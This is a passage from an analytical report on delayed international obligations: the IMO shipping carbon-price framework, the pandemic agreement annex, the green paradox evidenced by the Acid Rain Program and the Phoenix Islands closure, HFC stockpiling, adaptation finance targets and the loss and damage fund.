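In years without a pandemic, neither group loses anything that a voter would notice, which in Fearon's bargaining model leads to a long wait. Suppose that without the annex, each side loses 50 if a pandemic strikes and nothing otherwise. If both put the chance of a pandemic at 2 per cent a year, the expected loss is 1 each, which in Fearon's example meant an average wait of five years. If they put it at 10 per cent, the expected loss is 5 each and the wait falls to one year. The numbers are invented, and the model leaves out compromise, which is most of what the negotiators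 are working on. But it fits a pattern in which governments wrote the agreement while memories of Covid-19 were fresh and slowed down as those memories faded.

States that expect to need vaccines also have more to lose than states that control the factories if the next pandemic arrives before an annex is agreed, even though delay may now look like their best means of pressure. A country with the only samples of a new virus is in a strong bargaining position for perhaps a few weeks. Once a laboratory has published the sequence, companies can begin designing a vaccine without that country's help, and the advantage passes to whoever controls the factories.

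### A price on shipping emissions

The Net-Zero Framework, developed by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, came much closer to being a finished rule. IMO members agreed unanimously in 2023 that shipping should reach net-zero emissions by or around 2050, but that strategy is not legally binding. To bind shipowners, states have to amend Annex VI of MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships. Annex VI already limits the sulphur in ship fuel.

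The framework would apply to ocean-going ships above 5,000 gross tonnes, which produce more than 85 per cent of shipping emissions. It would set a strict limit and a more lenient one on the greenhouse gases a ship emits per unit of energy, and both would tighten over time. Dialogue Earth's *How countries failed to steer shipping to net zero* gives the charges as $100 a tonne for emissions between the two limits and $380 a tonne for emissions above the lenient one. If a ship emitted 10,000 tonnes more than the strict limit allows, and 2,000 of those were also above the lenient limit, its owner would pay $800,000 on the first 8,000 tonnes and $760,000 on the other 2,000, or $1.56 million in all. The money would go to a fund that rewards cleaner ships and helps developing countries. Owners whose ships do better than required could sell the surplus.

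Without a charge of this kind, few shipowners have a reason to switch fuels. In October 2026, conventional fuel oil cost $22.78 per gigajoule in Singapore and sustainable methanol cost $48.47, according to Platts data in Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay as shipping rules could slip* (2026).

The IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee first approves a draft amendment to the treaty, then adopts it at a later session, after the draft has circulated for at least six months. The committee approved the framework in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions (IMO, *Marine Environment Protection Committee (MEPC 83), 7 to 11 April 2025*, 2025). It then called an extraordinary session for October 2025 to adopt the framework.

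Adopting the IMO's net-zero framework for shipping requires the support of two thirds of the parties present and voting. In April, 80 per cent of the votes cast for or against were in favour, so adoption seemed likely. But *Industry Voices Disappointment and Concern* (Schuler, 2025) reports that before and during the October session, the Trump administration threatened tariffs and sanctions against countries that supported the framework. Singapore proposed a year's delay, and Saudi Arabia called for a vote. According to DieselNet's *IMO’s MEPC adjourns discussion on net-zero shipping for one year* (2025), 57 states voted to adjourn and 49 to continue.

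The rules of procedure helped the opponents. They needed more than a third of the votes to defeat the framework in an adoption vote and a majority to postpone it. A majority is harder to get, but a state could vote for postponement without voting against climate action. It is therefore unclear whether the framework would have failed an adoption vote in October 2025. If every state had voted on adoption as it did on the adjournment, the supporters would have had 46 per cent, far below the required two thirds, but some of the 57 states that voted to adjourn may have wanted more time rather than a defeat. Some developing countries told Dialogue Earth that they feared higher food prices and had no assurance that the money would pay for a fair transition. The totals don't show how many votes moved for that reason and how many because of American threats.

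### How the draft changed while it waited

When it announced the adjournment, IMO (2025) expected its members to use the year to work towards consensus, and they did. IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (2026) describes the regular session of April and May 2026, at which nearly 100 delegations spoke about the framework. The committee set up a working group and allowed members to submit new amendments to the draft it had approved a year earlier.

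That permission turned the wait into a second negotiation. By 20 November 2026, there were five competing sets of amendments, including the original, according to a draft EU Council decision reported in PortNews' *COP31 fails to agree climate pact as IMO resumes shipping emissions talks* (2026). Brazil, Liberia and Tuvalu each proposed one, and Australia, Canada, South Africa and the United Kingdom proposed another jointly. The working group met again from 23 to 27 November but did not agree on a text. Most of the states that spoke still supported the April 2025 design, according to a summary by University College London researchers in Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026). However, several delegations now argued that mandatory payments were outside the scope of MARPOL Annex VI, which would rule out the framework's central mechanism whatever price was set.

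The committee had kept Friday 4 December free for the extraordinary session to resume and vote. But on the opening Monday, the IMO extended the regular meeting through that Friday, and Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) concluded from this that adoption would have to wait until 2027. Reuters reported on 4 December, in The Straits Times' *UN shipping agency talks end without carbon price deal*, that the meeting had closed without agreement and that 2029 was now the earliest year for any carbon price on shipping.

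The committee approved an outline rather than a rule at its closing session. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the chair of the greenhouse gas talks put the outline forward, and it will serve as the basis for negotiations in April 2027. It replaces the two limits with a single limit that later splits in two, but it does not set a date for the split or the strictness of any of the limits. If the single limit were the lenient one and the price above it stayed at $380, the ship in the earlier example would pay $760,000, about half as much as before.

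The outline also lets companies invest in projects to cut shipping emissions instead of paying into the fund. A group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq proposed the idea. Companies could earn a return on these investments, so an owner who missed the target might profit from missing it. A delegate told Carbon Brief that if shipowners chose the projects, most of the money would go to commercially attractive ones and small island states would benefit last.

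Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*, points out that the original framework can technically still be adopted, but thinks it is increasingly unlikely to be adopted unchanged.

### Why fourteen months became two years

The committee lost about fourteen months between the adjournment in October 2025 and the end of the December 2026 meeting. The rule has been delayed by at least two years, from 2027 to 2029, and ships would start complying in 2030 instead of 2028.

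The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, told journalists that members may correct a draft's wording at any time, but that if they change its substance, it must circulate for another six months before adoption. Sixteen months must then pass before the text enters into force, according to PortNews (2026). If delegates agree on a new text in April 2027, the committee can adopt it in October 2027 at the earliest, and it can enter into force in February 2029. Had the committee adopted the original text in October 2025, the sixteen months would have ended in February 2027. Reopening the substance therefore added a six-month circulation period, which a vote on the old text in December 2026 would have avoided.

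In a statement attached to the new outline, Tonga warned that the outline only postponed the main disputes, and that the remaining differences might prove impossible to resolve at the next meeting. Compromise may be harder here than in the pandemic talks because some governments would rather have no deal, whereas Fearon's model assumes that each side prefers even the other's deal to none. The United States and Saudi Arabia oppose any mandatory price, and they avoid one for as long as no decision is made. The American proposal is for a voluntary reward scheme that would count liquefied natural gas as an eligible fuel.

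Supporters have also chosen to wait. Tristan Smith, a professor at University College London, leads the greenhouse gas delegation of IMarEST, a professional institute for marine engineers and scientists. He read the December outcome as a sign that the more ambitious negotiators still expect a stronger deal and think it worth the delay. Tunagur and Saul report in *Global Shipping Carbon Price Deal Unlikely as IMO Deadlock Persists* that one idea in circulation was to set weaker targets until 2040 and tougher ones afterwards. Such a deal would settle the present dispute by creating a new deferred obligation, and it would raise the same doubts about whether governments will keep to the later targets.

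Much of the industry that would pay the charge wants a decision. Nine shipping organisations called for consistent global rules in November 2026, because under separate national and regional charges an owner might pay more than once for the same emissions. The threat of regional rules makes delay expensive for shipowners, but it has much less effect on oil exporters, who have been holding out.

### Existing duties, vetoes and the fate of the text

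| | Climate pledge rules | Pandemic Agreement | Net-Zero Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding during the wait | The duty to submit a new pledge every five years | Nothing | Older MARPOL rules, but nothing from the framework |
| Who could block a decision | Any party that objected | More than a third of those voting in the Assembly; in practice, either large group | More than a third of those voting on adoption; a majority to adjourn |
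| The text by December 2026 | Katowice rules unchanged; features still undecided | Main text adopted; annex unfinished | Targets, price and two-limit structure reopened |

Consensus, the strictest of the three voting rules, may help explain the long silence on features, but it is also part of the reason the climate rules have the most stable text. Once the parties had adopted 2031 as the start of common time frames, a government that regretted the date needed everyone's agreement to move it. The shipping framework had no such protection, because the committee had approved it without adopting it.

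The formal voting rule is also a poor guide to who can block an agreement. The World Health Organization's constitution lets the Assembly adopt an agreement by a two-thirds vote, so the states that expect to need vaccines might be able to pass an annex over the objections of the states that manufacture them. They would gain little if the manufacturers' governments then refused to ratify. At the IMO, Dominguez said on the opening day of the committee's last meeting of 2026 that he would prefer to avoid another divisive vote. If the committee insists on broad agreement, a determined minority can block measures that the treaty allows a two-thirds majority to adopt.

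A second item on the IMO's agenda helps to separate the effect of the procedure from that of the subject. DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year* reports that the October 2025 session also had on its agenda a new emission control area for the North-East Atlantic, with tighter limits on sulphur, nitrogen oxides and soot. This proposal amended the same annex of the same treaty under the same voting rule, and the adjournment delayed it too. The committee adopted it at its next regular session, in spring 2026. It will enter into force on 1 September 2027 and take effect a year later. The procedure could evidently produce a rule with a firm date once the parties were willing, but they were unwilling to accept the global price.

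The climate rules may also be stable partly because they cost little to follow. Reporting a base year takes an official's time, while the shipping charge could cost the owner of a single ship more than a million dollars. Governments have less reason to reopen reporting rules, and the one item in the Paris talks that might have forced them to promise more still has no content.

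## Rushing to act before a rule applies

An anticipation effect is a change in behaviour that people make before a rule applies because they expect it. It can help or harm. The owner of a solvent plant who expects a ban in 2033 may convert the plant early, or may run it harder while that is still legal. *The blue paradox* (McDermott, Meng and colleagues, 2019) gives two harmful examples from the United States. Calls for tougher gun laws after the Sandy Hook massacre of 2012 set off a surge in gun sales. In North Carolina, landowners cleared forest before red-cockaded woodpeckers could settle in it, because the Endangered Species Act would then have restricted their use of the land.

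Economists have studied the problem most closely for fossil fuels. In 2008 Hans-Werner Sinn argued that owners of coal, oil and gas who expect climate policy to shrink their future market will sell more now, so a policy meant to cut emissions raises them at first. He called this the green paradox. A rule with a distant start date is the simplest case, but a carbon tax that applies at once can have the same effect if it rises fast enough.

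### The abundance effect

Suppose the owners of a coal deposit hold 100 units and would sell 10 a year for ten years. The government announces a cap of 7 units a year for years 4 to 10. The owners can sell 49 units under the cap, which leaves 51 for the first three years, or 17 a year. Sales during the wait rise by 70 per cent, and total sales over the ten years are still 100 units.

Di Maria, Smulders and van der Werf (2012), in *Absolute abundance and relative scarcity*, call this the abundance effect, because fuel that owners cannot sell under the cap makes fuel more plentiful at other times. Their proof, set out in a 2008 working paper with the same main title, rests on how an owner chooses when to sell. An owner can sell a unit today and invest the money, or keep the unit and sell it later. The owner is indifferent between the two only if the price rises at the rate of interest in every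 year when the cap does not bind. A cap that binds for some years forces owners to move sales to the years before and after, when the extra fuel lowers the price and buyers use more.

The ten-year example exaggerates the rush because it gives owners nowhere to move their sales except forward. Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2013), in *Going Full Circle*, use a version of the model with no final year. Use falls at a steady rate of ρ/η a year, where ρ is the discount rate and 1/η measures how strongly demand responds to price. If S is the stock, R₀ the rate of use just after the announcement, C the cap, T the date it starts and H the date it stops binding, then

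S = (η/ρ) · R₀ · (1 − e^(−ρT/η)) + C · (H − T) + (η/ρ) · C.

The three terms are the amounts sold before the cap, while it binds, and afterwards. Suppose the stock is again 100 and ρ/η is 0.1. Without a cap, use would start at 10 units a year and fall by about a tenth each year. If a cap of 5 units a year will apply after three years, solving the equation gives a starting rate of 10.6 units a year.

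| Units sold | No cap | Cap of 5 a year after year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First 3 years | 25.9 | 27.5 |
| Next 4.5 years | 26.9 | 22.5 |
| All later years | 47.2 | 50.0 |

Owners have to move a little over 4 units out of the capped years, and they sell only about a third of those during the wait, so early use rises by 6 per cent rather than 70. Early use rises in both examples, but the size of the increase depends heavily on how long the fuel would have lasted and how tight the cap is.

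*Going Full Circle* also proves that early use after the announcement is higher when demand responds more to price. But use would be higher with responsive demand even without the policy, so the proof does not show that the announcement causes a larger increase. A larger increase does seem likely, because owners can only sell more coal early if somebody will buy it.

### The ordering effect

A cap on pollution, unlike a cap on fuel, also changes which fuel people use first. Suppose a unit of clean coal emits 1 tonne of sulfur dioxide and a unit of dirty coal emits 2. Under a limit of 10 tonnes a year, a power station can burn 10 units of clean coal but only 5 of dirty coal. Clean coal is therefore worth more once the limit applies, so the station has a reason to save it until then. If the station had been burning 5 units of each a year, it was emitting 15 tonnes. If it switches to 10 units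 of dirty coal a year during the wait, it emits 20 tonnes a year while producing the same amount of electricity.

This ordering effect never counteracts the abundance effect in the model and may add to it. However, the model assumes that the two fuels are perfect substitutes and that the start date is certain. A power station whose boiler suits one kind of coal cannot so freely change which coal it buys first.

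### Fuel that may stay in the ground

Both examples of the abundance effect assume that owners will eventually sell the whole stock. That is reasonable for a small deposit that is cheap to mine. It is less reasonable for coal in general, because owners dig the cheapest seams first and costs rise as they go. At some point the next unit costs more to mine than buyers will pay, and the rest stays in the ground.

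In the ten-year example, the cap displaces 21 units. If all of them are too expensive to sell early at a lower price, use in the first three years stays at 10 a year and the ten-year total falls from 100 to 79. If owners sell 6 of them early, use during the wait rises to 12 a year, but the total still falls to 85. Reyer Gerlagh, an economist whose work Di Maria and colleagues review in *Going Full Circle*, distinguishes a weak green paradox, which is a rise in current emissions, from a strong one, which is a rise in the total damage from emissions over time, with later damage discounted. Gerlagh studied the arrival of cheaper clean energy rather than an announced cap. Assuming constant extraction costs, he found both paradoxes. When costs rose with the amount already extracted, he found only the weak one, because the effect of leaving fuel in the ground outweighed the early increase in emissions.

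The 85-unit case has the same pattern. Carbon dioxide accumulates over decades, so a smaller total probably matters more than three years of higher emissions. With solvent in a river, those three years could matter more if the higher concentration kills fish and the population does not recover.

The paradox can occur even when fuel is not scarce. Smulders, Tsur and Zemel (2010), in *Announcing Climate Policy*, assume unlimited fossil fuel at a constant cost and still find that emissions rise before an announced carbon tax. Households expect the tax to reduce output, so they save more beforehand to protect later consumption. Their savings pay for machines and buildings, which need energy, and most of that energy comes from cheap fossil fuel until the tax begins. The result also holds when households do not know the start date. It requires a condition on how productive capital is and how strongly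 people prefer steady consumption, which Smulders, Tsur and Zemel believe any realistic figures would meet. The mechanism needs a tax large enough to change saving across a whole economy, so it would hardly apply to a ban on one industrial chemical.

### When the date moves

Governments often announce a date and then postpone it. Australia planned an emissions trading scheme for 2010, postponed it in April of that year until after 2012, and then introduced a carbon tax in July 2012 instead. In *Announcing is Bad, Delaying is Worse*, Jus and Meier (2012) cite this case and model a single resource owner facing a tax that the government postpones on the day it was due. The owner has already sold more than usual to beat the first date, and then brings more sales forward into the unexpected untaxed years. Jus and Meier prove that the owner's total extraction is higher at every later point than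 if the government had kept the first date or had announced the later one from the start.

The model with a cap of 5 units a year gives a sense of the amounts.

| Units sold | By the end of year 3 | By the end of year 6 |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 25.9 | 45.1 |
| Cap due after year 3 and kept | 27.5 | 42.5 |
| Cap due after year 6 and kept | 26.0 | 45.2 |
| Cap due after year 3, postponed that day to year 6 | 27.5 | 46.3 |

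By the end of year 6, the owners have sold more under the postponed cap than they would have with no policy. Under the cap that arrives on time, they have sold less, because the cap has more than offset the early rush. The taxes that Jus and Meier chose would not have offset it. One of them takes a constant share of profits. If it had applied from the first day, it would not have changed an owner's plans, because it reduces every year's profit by the same proportion. Only the wait has any effect in their model, and that effect is entirely harmful. Their proof is therefore good evidence that postponement does harm, but poor evidence that an announced policy is worse than none.

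The result also depends on the owner believing the first date. Owners who had seen several postponements would no longer believe the government or prepare for the rule. They would not rush to beat the next deadline, which may weaken the green paradox, but they would not invest in clean equipment either. In the game between Arvia and Belmar, that lack of investment is enough to make governments postpone again.

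### The Acid Rain Program

The US Acid Rain Program gave economists an early chance to test these ideas. It capped sulfur dioxide from coal-fired power stations and let their owners trade allowances to emit it. President George H. W. Bush signed it into law on 15 November 1990. The cap applied to 263 older, dirtier generating units from January 1995 and to almost all the others from 2000. Power stations bought more than 90 per cent of American coal, and the country imported and exported very little, so mine owners who expected to lose sales had few other customers.

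In their 2012 paper on the abundance and ordering effects, Di Maria and colleagues used the program as a case study and reported that both effects were statistically and economically significant. Two of them, Corrado Di Maria and Edwin van der Werf, then studied the same program with Ian Lange in *Should we be worried about the green paradox?* (2014). They found strong evidence that coal prices fell, some indication that power stations might have used more coal, and no evidence that the stations switched to dirtier coal. The two papers' findings differ somewhat on the abundance effect and sharply on the ordering effect.

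In the working-paper version, Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2012) tested each step using records of coal deliveries from 1986 to 1994. They compared the plants that would face the 1995 cap with other plants in the same states. Many of those other plants had less scope to respond to cheap or dirty coal because earlier federal rules already limited their emissions.

- The price of coal on the spot market, where plants buy without a long-term contract, was about 9 per cent lower in 1990–1992 than in 1987–1989. The discount for high-sulfur coal widened by about 40 per cent.
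- The plants facing the cap did not buy significantly more coal, measured by its heat content, than the comparison plants.
- Those that bought over 40 per cent of their coal on the spot market were an exception. They increased their purchases by roughly 14 to 17 per cent relative to the other plants facing the cap.
- On the spot market, plants facing the cap bought cleaner coal than before, relative to the comparison plants.

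The price result is weaker than the others because it has no comparison group. It compares prices across years, so anything else that changed in those years could have contributed. Prices in 1991 were also only about 5 cents per million British thermal units (a measure of heat) below those of 1989, compared with an average drop of 14 cents between the two periods. But the government proposed the program in the summer of 1989, so mine owners may have begun cutting prices that year.

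The finding about plants that relied on the spot market has a different weakness. Plants that need extra coal tend to buy it on the spot market, so a high share of spot purchases may result from higher coal use rather than cause it. Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf got similar results when they classified plants by their purchases over the whole period, which reduces this worry but does not remove it.

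The disagreement over the ordering effect may arise partly because prices and quantities responded differently. The discount for high-sulfur coal widened, as the theory predicts, but power stations did not respond by using more of it. The later study probably deserves more weight on what they burned, because it follows individual plants and compares them with a group that followed the same trend before 1990. Di Maria and van der Werf seem to have agreed. In *Going Full Circle*, they and Lange call the later study the only empirical test of the green paradox they know of, and cite the paper with Smulders for its theory.

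Power stations had good reasons not to burn more coal. Most coal was sold at prices already agreed in contracts that lasted about ten years on average. Large coal plants often run above 80 per cent of capacity, so they had little room to generate more. Cheaper coal could displace some natural gas but not nuclear power, which cost even less to run, and households do not use much more electricity when its price falls a little. Building a new plant to exploit four years of cheap coal would not have paid. Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf concluded in 2012 that market conditions and other regulation had prevented a green paradox. In 2014 they wrote that these had "largely" prevented one, which better fits the exception for plants that bought coal on the spot market.

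### The Phoenix Islands

Fishing boats have fewer constraints than power stations and can reach an area facing closure within days. Kiribati, an island state in the central Pacific, closed the Phoenix Islands Protected Area to all commercial fishing on 1 January 2015. The area is about the size of California, and Kiribati had previously banned fishing in only a small part of it.

McDermott and colleagues used satellite tracking of fishing vessels from 2012 to 2016 to compare fishing in the area with fishing around the Line and Gilbert Islands, the other two island groups of Kiribati. Those waters are 500 to 1,000 kilometres away and have mostly the same species of tuna. The researchers could not observe when captains began to expect a closure, so they used 1 September 2013, the date of the earliest mention of a full closure they found through Google. The ban began sixteen months later.

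Until then, fishing effort in the two regions had followed almost the same path. It then rose in the protected area but not around the other islands. When the ban began, fishing in the protected area fell to nearly zero. The researchers estimated the earlier increase at 130 per cent relative to the comparison waters. This extra fishing equalled what the ban prevented in its first year and a half, so the closure did not produce a net reduction in fishing hours until the middle of 2016. The researchers did not measure fish stocks, but they suggest that the harm could be greater than this, since heavy fishing may have pushed some stocks below the level from which they recover easily.

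Their finding is surprising because no one owned the fish. Where anyone can fish, standard theory predicts that boats keep arriving until there is no profit left, so an announcement should not attract more. McDermott and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The fishery may not yet have reached that point. Kiribati sold fishing rights, which kept some competitors out. And fleets that knew the area well may have treated parts of it as their own. In support of the last explanation, the researchers found that each fleet increased its fishing roughly in proportion to how much it already fished there. South Korean vessels fished the most both before and after September 2013.

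Hanich, Rotjan and colleagues (2018), in *Unraveling the blue paradox*, reject the whole account. They attribute the surge of 2014 to 2016 to a strong El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. They point out that fishing also rose on the high seas and in the waters of several other countries, where no closure was imminent.

Two features of the original study count against this objection. A surge across the whole region should also have appeared around the Line and Gilbert Islands, but McDermott and colleagues found none there. They also adjusted for sea surface temperature in each region, which did not change the result. But local temperature is an imperfect guide to where tuna go. If El Niño drew fish to the Phoenix Islands and not to the other two groups, boats following the fish could be mistaken for boats racing to beat the ban. A useful further comparison would be with the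 Phoenix Islands waters that were not going to close, which the study left out. El Niño should have affected them in much the same way, and the closure gave boats no reason to hurry there. However, boats crowding into the protected area might have left these waters emptier than usual.

The sharp divergence before the closure makes some rush to fish plausible, but the 130 per cent figure is too precise to apply to other reserves while its cause is in dispute. McDermott and colleagues do apply it more widely, in a rough calculation. They estimate that if governments announced reserves covering 30 per cent of the sea and boats everywhere responded in the same way, the share of the world's fisheries that are overfished would rise temporarily from 65 to 72 per cent. They recommend designing policies in less time, which would shorten the rush but also leave less time for public meetings and scientific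 studies.

### Stockpiles and inflated baselines

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are refrigerant gases that countries are phasing down under the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol. They allow another kind of rush, because buyers can store them in cylinders. Suppose importers sell 100 tonnes a year and a quota will allow them to import 60. If they import an extra 80 tonnes before the quota begins, they can legally keep selling 100 tonnes a year for two years after it starts. The stockpile postpones the shortage that would have made customers change their equipment, though it does not necessarily add to total emissions. A regulator who looks only at imports would see a sharp fall in the first year of the quota and could mistake it for success.

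The second opportunity is to raise the baseline. Under the Kigali Amendment, each country's baseline depends partly on its average HFC production and consumption over three specified years. If a country produces 100 tonnes a year and its baseline depends only on production, a 10 per cent cut leaves it 90. If it raises production to 130 tonnes in each of the three years, the same cut leaves it 117, which is more than it produced before. The extra output does harm in the baseline years and loosens the limit in every later year. A company has a similar incentive if it expects its government to share out the national quota according to past sales.

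The coal study shows that people do not always act on such incentives. Higher output during the baseline years could mean that a producer was inflating its baseline, or just that demand for cooling was growing. Output that rose faster than sales, or fell back as soon as the last baseline year ended, would be better evidence of baseline inflation. Better evidence of stockpiling would be imports that jumped just before a quota and dropped just after it, with no matching change in equipment use.

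Both kinds of behaviour are easier to prevent than early extraction. Negotiators can use past years as the baseline, so that nobody can change the figures. Governments can also count stored gas against the first years of a quota.

### When notice leads people to comply early

The power stations facing the 1995 sulfur cap began buying cleaner coal as early as 1991, the opposite of what the ordering effect predicts. Falling rail charges explain some of the general move to low-sulfur coal from the western states, but the difference remained after Di Maria and colleagues controlled for rail prices. Their results also suggest that plants moved to cleaner coal in states whose regulators had to approve a compliance plan in advance. A company that has to show a regulator in 1993 how it will meet a 1995 limit has a reason to try the new coal before then, and would find it awkward to burn the dirtiest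 coal on the market in the meantime.

Firms may also start early because, as Smulders and colleagues note, spreading cuts over several years is cheaper than making a large cut suddenly. If they can also save credits for early cuts and use them later, each tonne they avoid during the wait is worth money. The Kyoto Protocol gave countries no such credit for cuts made before its first commitment period began in 2008, according to Di Maria and colleagues' 2008 paper.

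However, early cuts are not always the best use of the wait. The same paper cites the economist Peter Kennedy, who found that extra policies to force cuts before a ceiling applies can lead firms to buy too much of today's equipment and do too little research. If a much better clean plant will be available in 2032, an owner who converts in 2028 just to show progress may be stuck with the worse design for twenty years.

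Whether advance notice of a rule does more good or harm depends largely on how much of the restricted activity people can do before the rule applies. A power station cannot generate next year's electricity early, and one tied to a ten-year coal contract cannot take much advantage of a lower price, so its owner can use the wait for little except preparing to comply. A fishing fleet facing a closed area can catch tuna now that it would otherwise have caught next year, and it has no equipment to convert, because it can comply only by leaving.

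## Who is exposed while an obligation waits

Exposure is the harm the rule would have prevented during the wait if it had applied on time. Suppose solvent in the rivers makes 100 people ill every year and a ban would prevent 70 of those cases. Over a six-year wait, the exposure is 420 of the 600 cases, because the other 180 would have occurred even with the ban. "On time" means the earliest date on which the duty could sensibly have started. If owners needed two years to convert their plants, only the other four years count, and the exposure is 280 cases.

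### How harm adds up during a wait

Some harm stops as soon as the rule takes effect. For example, if a solvent's fumes make workers ill, new cases end when plants stop using the solvent. If the preventable harm is h a year and the avoidable lag is L years, the exposure is hL. If more plants open each year and the harm grows at a yearly rate g, the yearly amounts are h, h(1 + g), h(1 + g)² and so on, which add up to h[(1 + g)^L − 1]/g over the L years.

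Other harm accumulates, as when solvent settles in the riverbed and keeps poisoning fish after the discharges end. If each year's discharge adds h to the harm in that year and every later year, the total over a wait of L years is hL(L + 1)/2. After the wait, people still suffer hL a year until the solvent decays or someone removes it.

Harm can also become irreversible, as when a fish species dies out. If the chance of an irreversible loss K is q in each year, the average exposure over a wait of L years is K[1 − (1 − q)^L].

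The table compares waits of six and twelve years. In every row, harm is 10 in the first year, g is 10 per cent, q is 5 per cent and K is 200.

| Kind of harm | Six-year wait | Twelve-year wait |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, stops with the rule | 60 | 120 |
| Growing, stops with the rule | 77 | 214 |
| Accumulating | 210, then 60 a year | 780, then 120 a year |
| Irreversible loss (average) | 53 | 92 |

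Doubling the wait doubles the exposure only if the harm is constant. If the harm accumulates, the exposure almost quadruples, and much of it comes after the ban has started. The average for an irreversible loss rises more slowly because the parties can lose the fish only once. No later rule will bring them back, however. That row also assumes the same risk every year. If the fish die out only when the solvent reaches a certain concentration, they might get through the first ten years of waiting without lasting harm and then all die in the eleventh.

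### A finance target for 2035

Adaptation finance helps poorer countries prepare for climate change, for instance by paying for sea walls and flood warnings. COP30, the climate summit of 2025, called for governments to triple it by 2035. This call is looser than a deferred obligation. Article 9 of the Paris Agreement requires developed countries to provide climate finance but does not set an amount.

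At COP31 the African Group wanted at least $120 billion a year by 2035, with a clear baseline and a path for reaching it, according to Daily Maverick's *Longest-ever UN climate talks collapse over fossil fuels and funding* (2026). It also asked for a separate agenda item, but the proposal did not win consensus at the opening session, according to allAfrica's *Africa's Push to Triple Adaptation Finance Left Off Official COP31 Agenda* (2026). The $120 billion figure was dropped from the draft cover text, Eco-Business' *COP31 draft retains adaptation finance pledge* reports. Language on a baseline and a path was also dropped from the separate adaptation decision that the parties adopted, according to Down To Earth. Even the failed cover text would have left the baseline open until November 2027, a former Indian negotiator says in Business Today's *COP31 promises to triple adaptation finance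 by 2035* (2026).

The most likely baselines for tripling adaptation finance are far apart. Governments agreed at Glasgow in 2021 to double this finance from its 2019 level to about $40 billion by 2025. According to the Mail & Guardian's *Climate adaptation funding falling far short of what countries need* (2026), the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) put flows in 2024 at between $28.2 billion and $31.7 billion, but thinks the Glasgow goal could still have been met in 2025. Depending on the baseline, tripling would mean $85 billion to $120 billion a year.

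A target that sets only the final year's amount also leaves open how much donors deliver in total. Suppose annual finance starts at $40 billion in 2025. If it rises by $8 billion a year, it reaches $120 billion in 2035, and donors deliver $840 billion over the ten years from 2026. If they instead hold it at $40 billion for nine years and triple it in the tenth, they meet the same target but deliver only $480 billion.

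| Level in 2025 | Total for 2026–2035, steady rise | Total for 2026–2035, no rise until the last year |
|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | $840 billion | $480 billion |
| $28.2 billion | $592 billion | $338 billion |

A steady rise from the lower baseline delivers more money than a late jump from the higher one. Ghana's minister told COP31 that "a commitment without a baseline cannot be called finance", as Mail & Guardian reported. But if negotiators fixed the baseline at $40 billion without a schedule of increases, donors could still withhold $360 billion over the decade without missing the target. Keeping budgets flat until the final year also makes donors less likely to reach the target, because they would probably find it hard to triple their budgets in a single year.

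The exposure is the damage that the missing $360 billion would have prevented. If every $1 billion spent on sea walls and drains prevents $100 million of losses in each later year, the flat path would cause $132 billion of extra losses by the end of 2035. It would then cause another $36 billion a year for as long as the missing works would have lasted. The rate of return is invented, but the pattern is realistic, because a sea wall that a country builds in 2027 protects people for longer than one it builds in 2035.

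Most unmet need would remain on either path. UNEP estimates that developing countries need $305 billion a year, or $420 billion by 2035 after inflation, and that tripled funding would cover 20 to 29 per cent of that need. For the least developed countries and small island states, it could cover 49 to 84 per cent. If the funding starts late, these countries therefore suffer proportionally more harm that it could have prevented. Some of that harm will be permanent, since UNEP warns that losses become unavoidable once communities reach the limits of their ability to cope.

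### Four years of the loss and damage fund

The Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage is meant to help poorer countries recover from damage that has already happened, whereas money for adaptation is meant to prevent damage. COP27 decided to create the fund in November 2022, a committee spent the next year designing it, and COP28 approved the design in Dubai in 2023. Contributions are voluntary, so the agreement to create the fund did not oblige any country to pay into it.

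According to Climate Funds Update (2026), a guide to the fund's finances and rules, the board first met in April 2024 and spent most of that year on institutional arrangements, including an agreement with the World Bank to hold the money. In April 2025 it set aside $250 million for a trial phase, with grants of $5 million to $20 million per project, and it invited proposals that November.

Countries had until 15 June 2026 to apply, and almost 100 requests arrived on the last day, according to Dawn's *Frontline communities face longer wait for funds* (2026). In all, 119 countries submitted 176 requests for about $2.8 billion. In July the board raised the allocation to $342 million but postponed its first approvals until December. The fund said it needed more time to assess the requests (FRLD, 2026). At an average of $15 million each, $342 million would pay for about 22 projects.

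| Date | Pledged | Paid in | Paid out |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | $661 million | None | None |
| April 2025 | Almost $800 million | $321 million | None |
| February 2026 | $817 million | $445 million | None |
| July 2026 | $822 million | $474 million | None |

The April 2025 figures come from Eco-Business' *Concerns emerge over scaled down loss and damage fund*. The $474 million is what the World Bank reported as available in July 2026, according to *Loss & Damage Fund* (Palmuu, 2026). It includes $26.68 million in promissory notes that the fund had not yet cashed. AFP's *After Nepal floods, loss and damage fund seeks way forward* reported on 11 November 2026, almost four years after COP27, that the fund had still paid out nothing.

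A government that pledges money to the fund has to sign a contribution agreement and then transfer the money, and either step can take years. In February 2026 Italy had not signed for its €100 million, nor France for about half of its €100 million, and together these amounts made up about four fifths of the unsigned total. The United Arab Emirates had signed for $100 million but paid only $15 million. By July, $197 million in pledges was still unsigned, and governments had signed for another $128 million but not paid it. The fund expected to receive that $128 million in instalments until 2028. Governments can also cut their pledges, as the United Kingdom did earlier in 2026 when it halved its pledge to another climate fund, the Green Climate Fund.

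In August 2026, rock and ice fell from a glacier and set off floods on Nepal's Bhote Koshi river. The floods killed at least 1,451 people and left 5,745 missing, according to Down To Earth's *Loss and Damage Fund sets aside $21.6 million for Nepal floods* (2026). Nepal asked the fund for help on 31 August. About seven weeks later, the fund's board held its first extraordinary meeting and provisionally set aside $20 million for the country, plus $1.6 million in fees. Nepal still had to make a formal application, which the board would consider in December, according to Hindustan Times' *In a first, UN's Loss and Damage Fund sets aside $21.6 million*.

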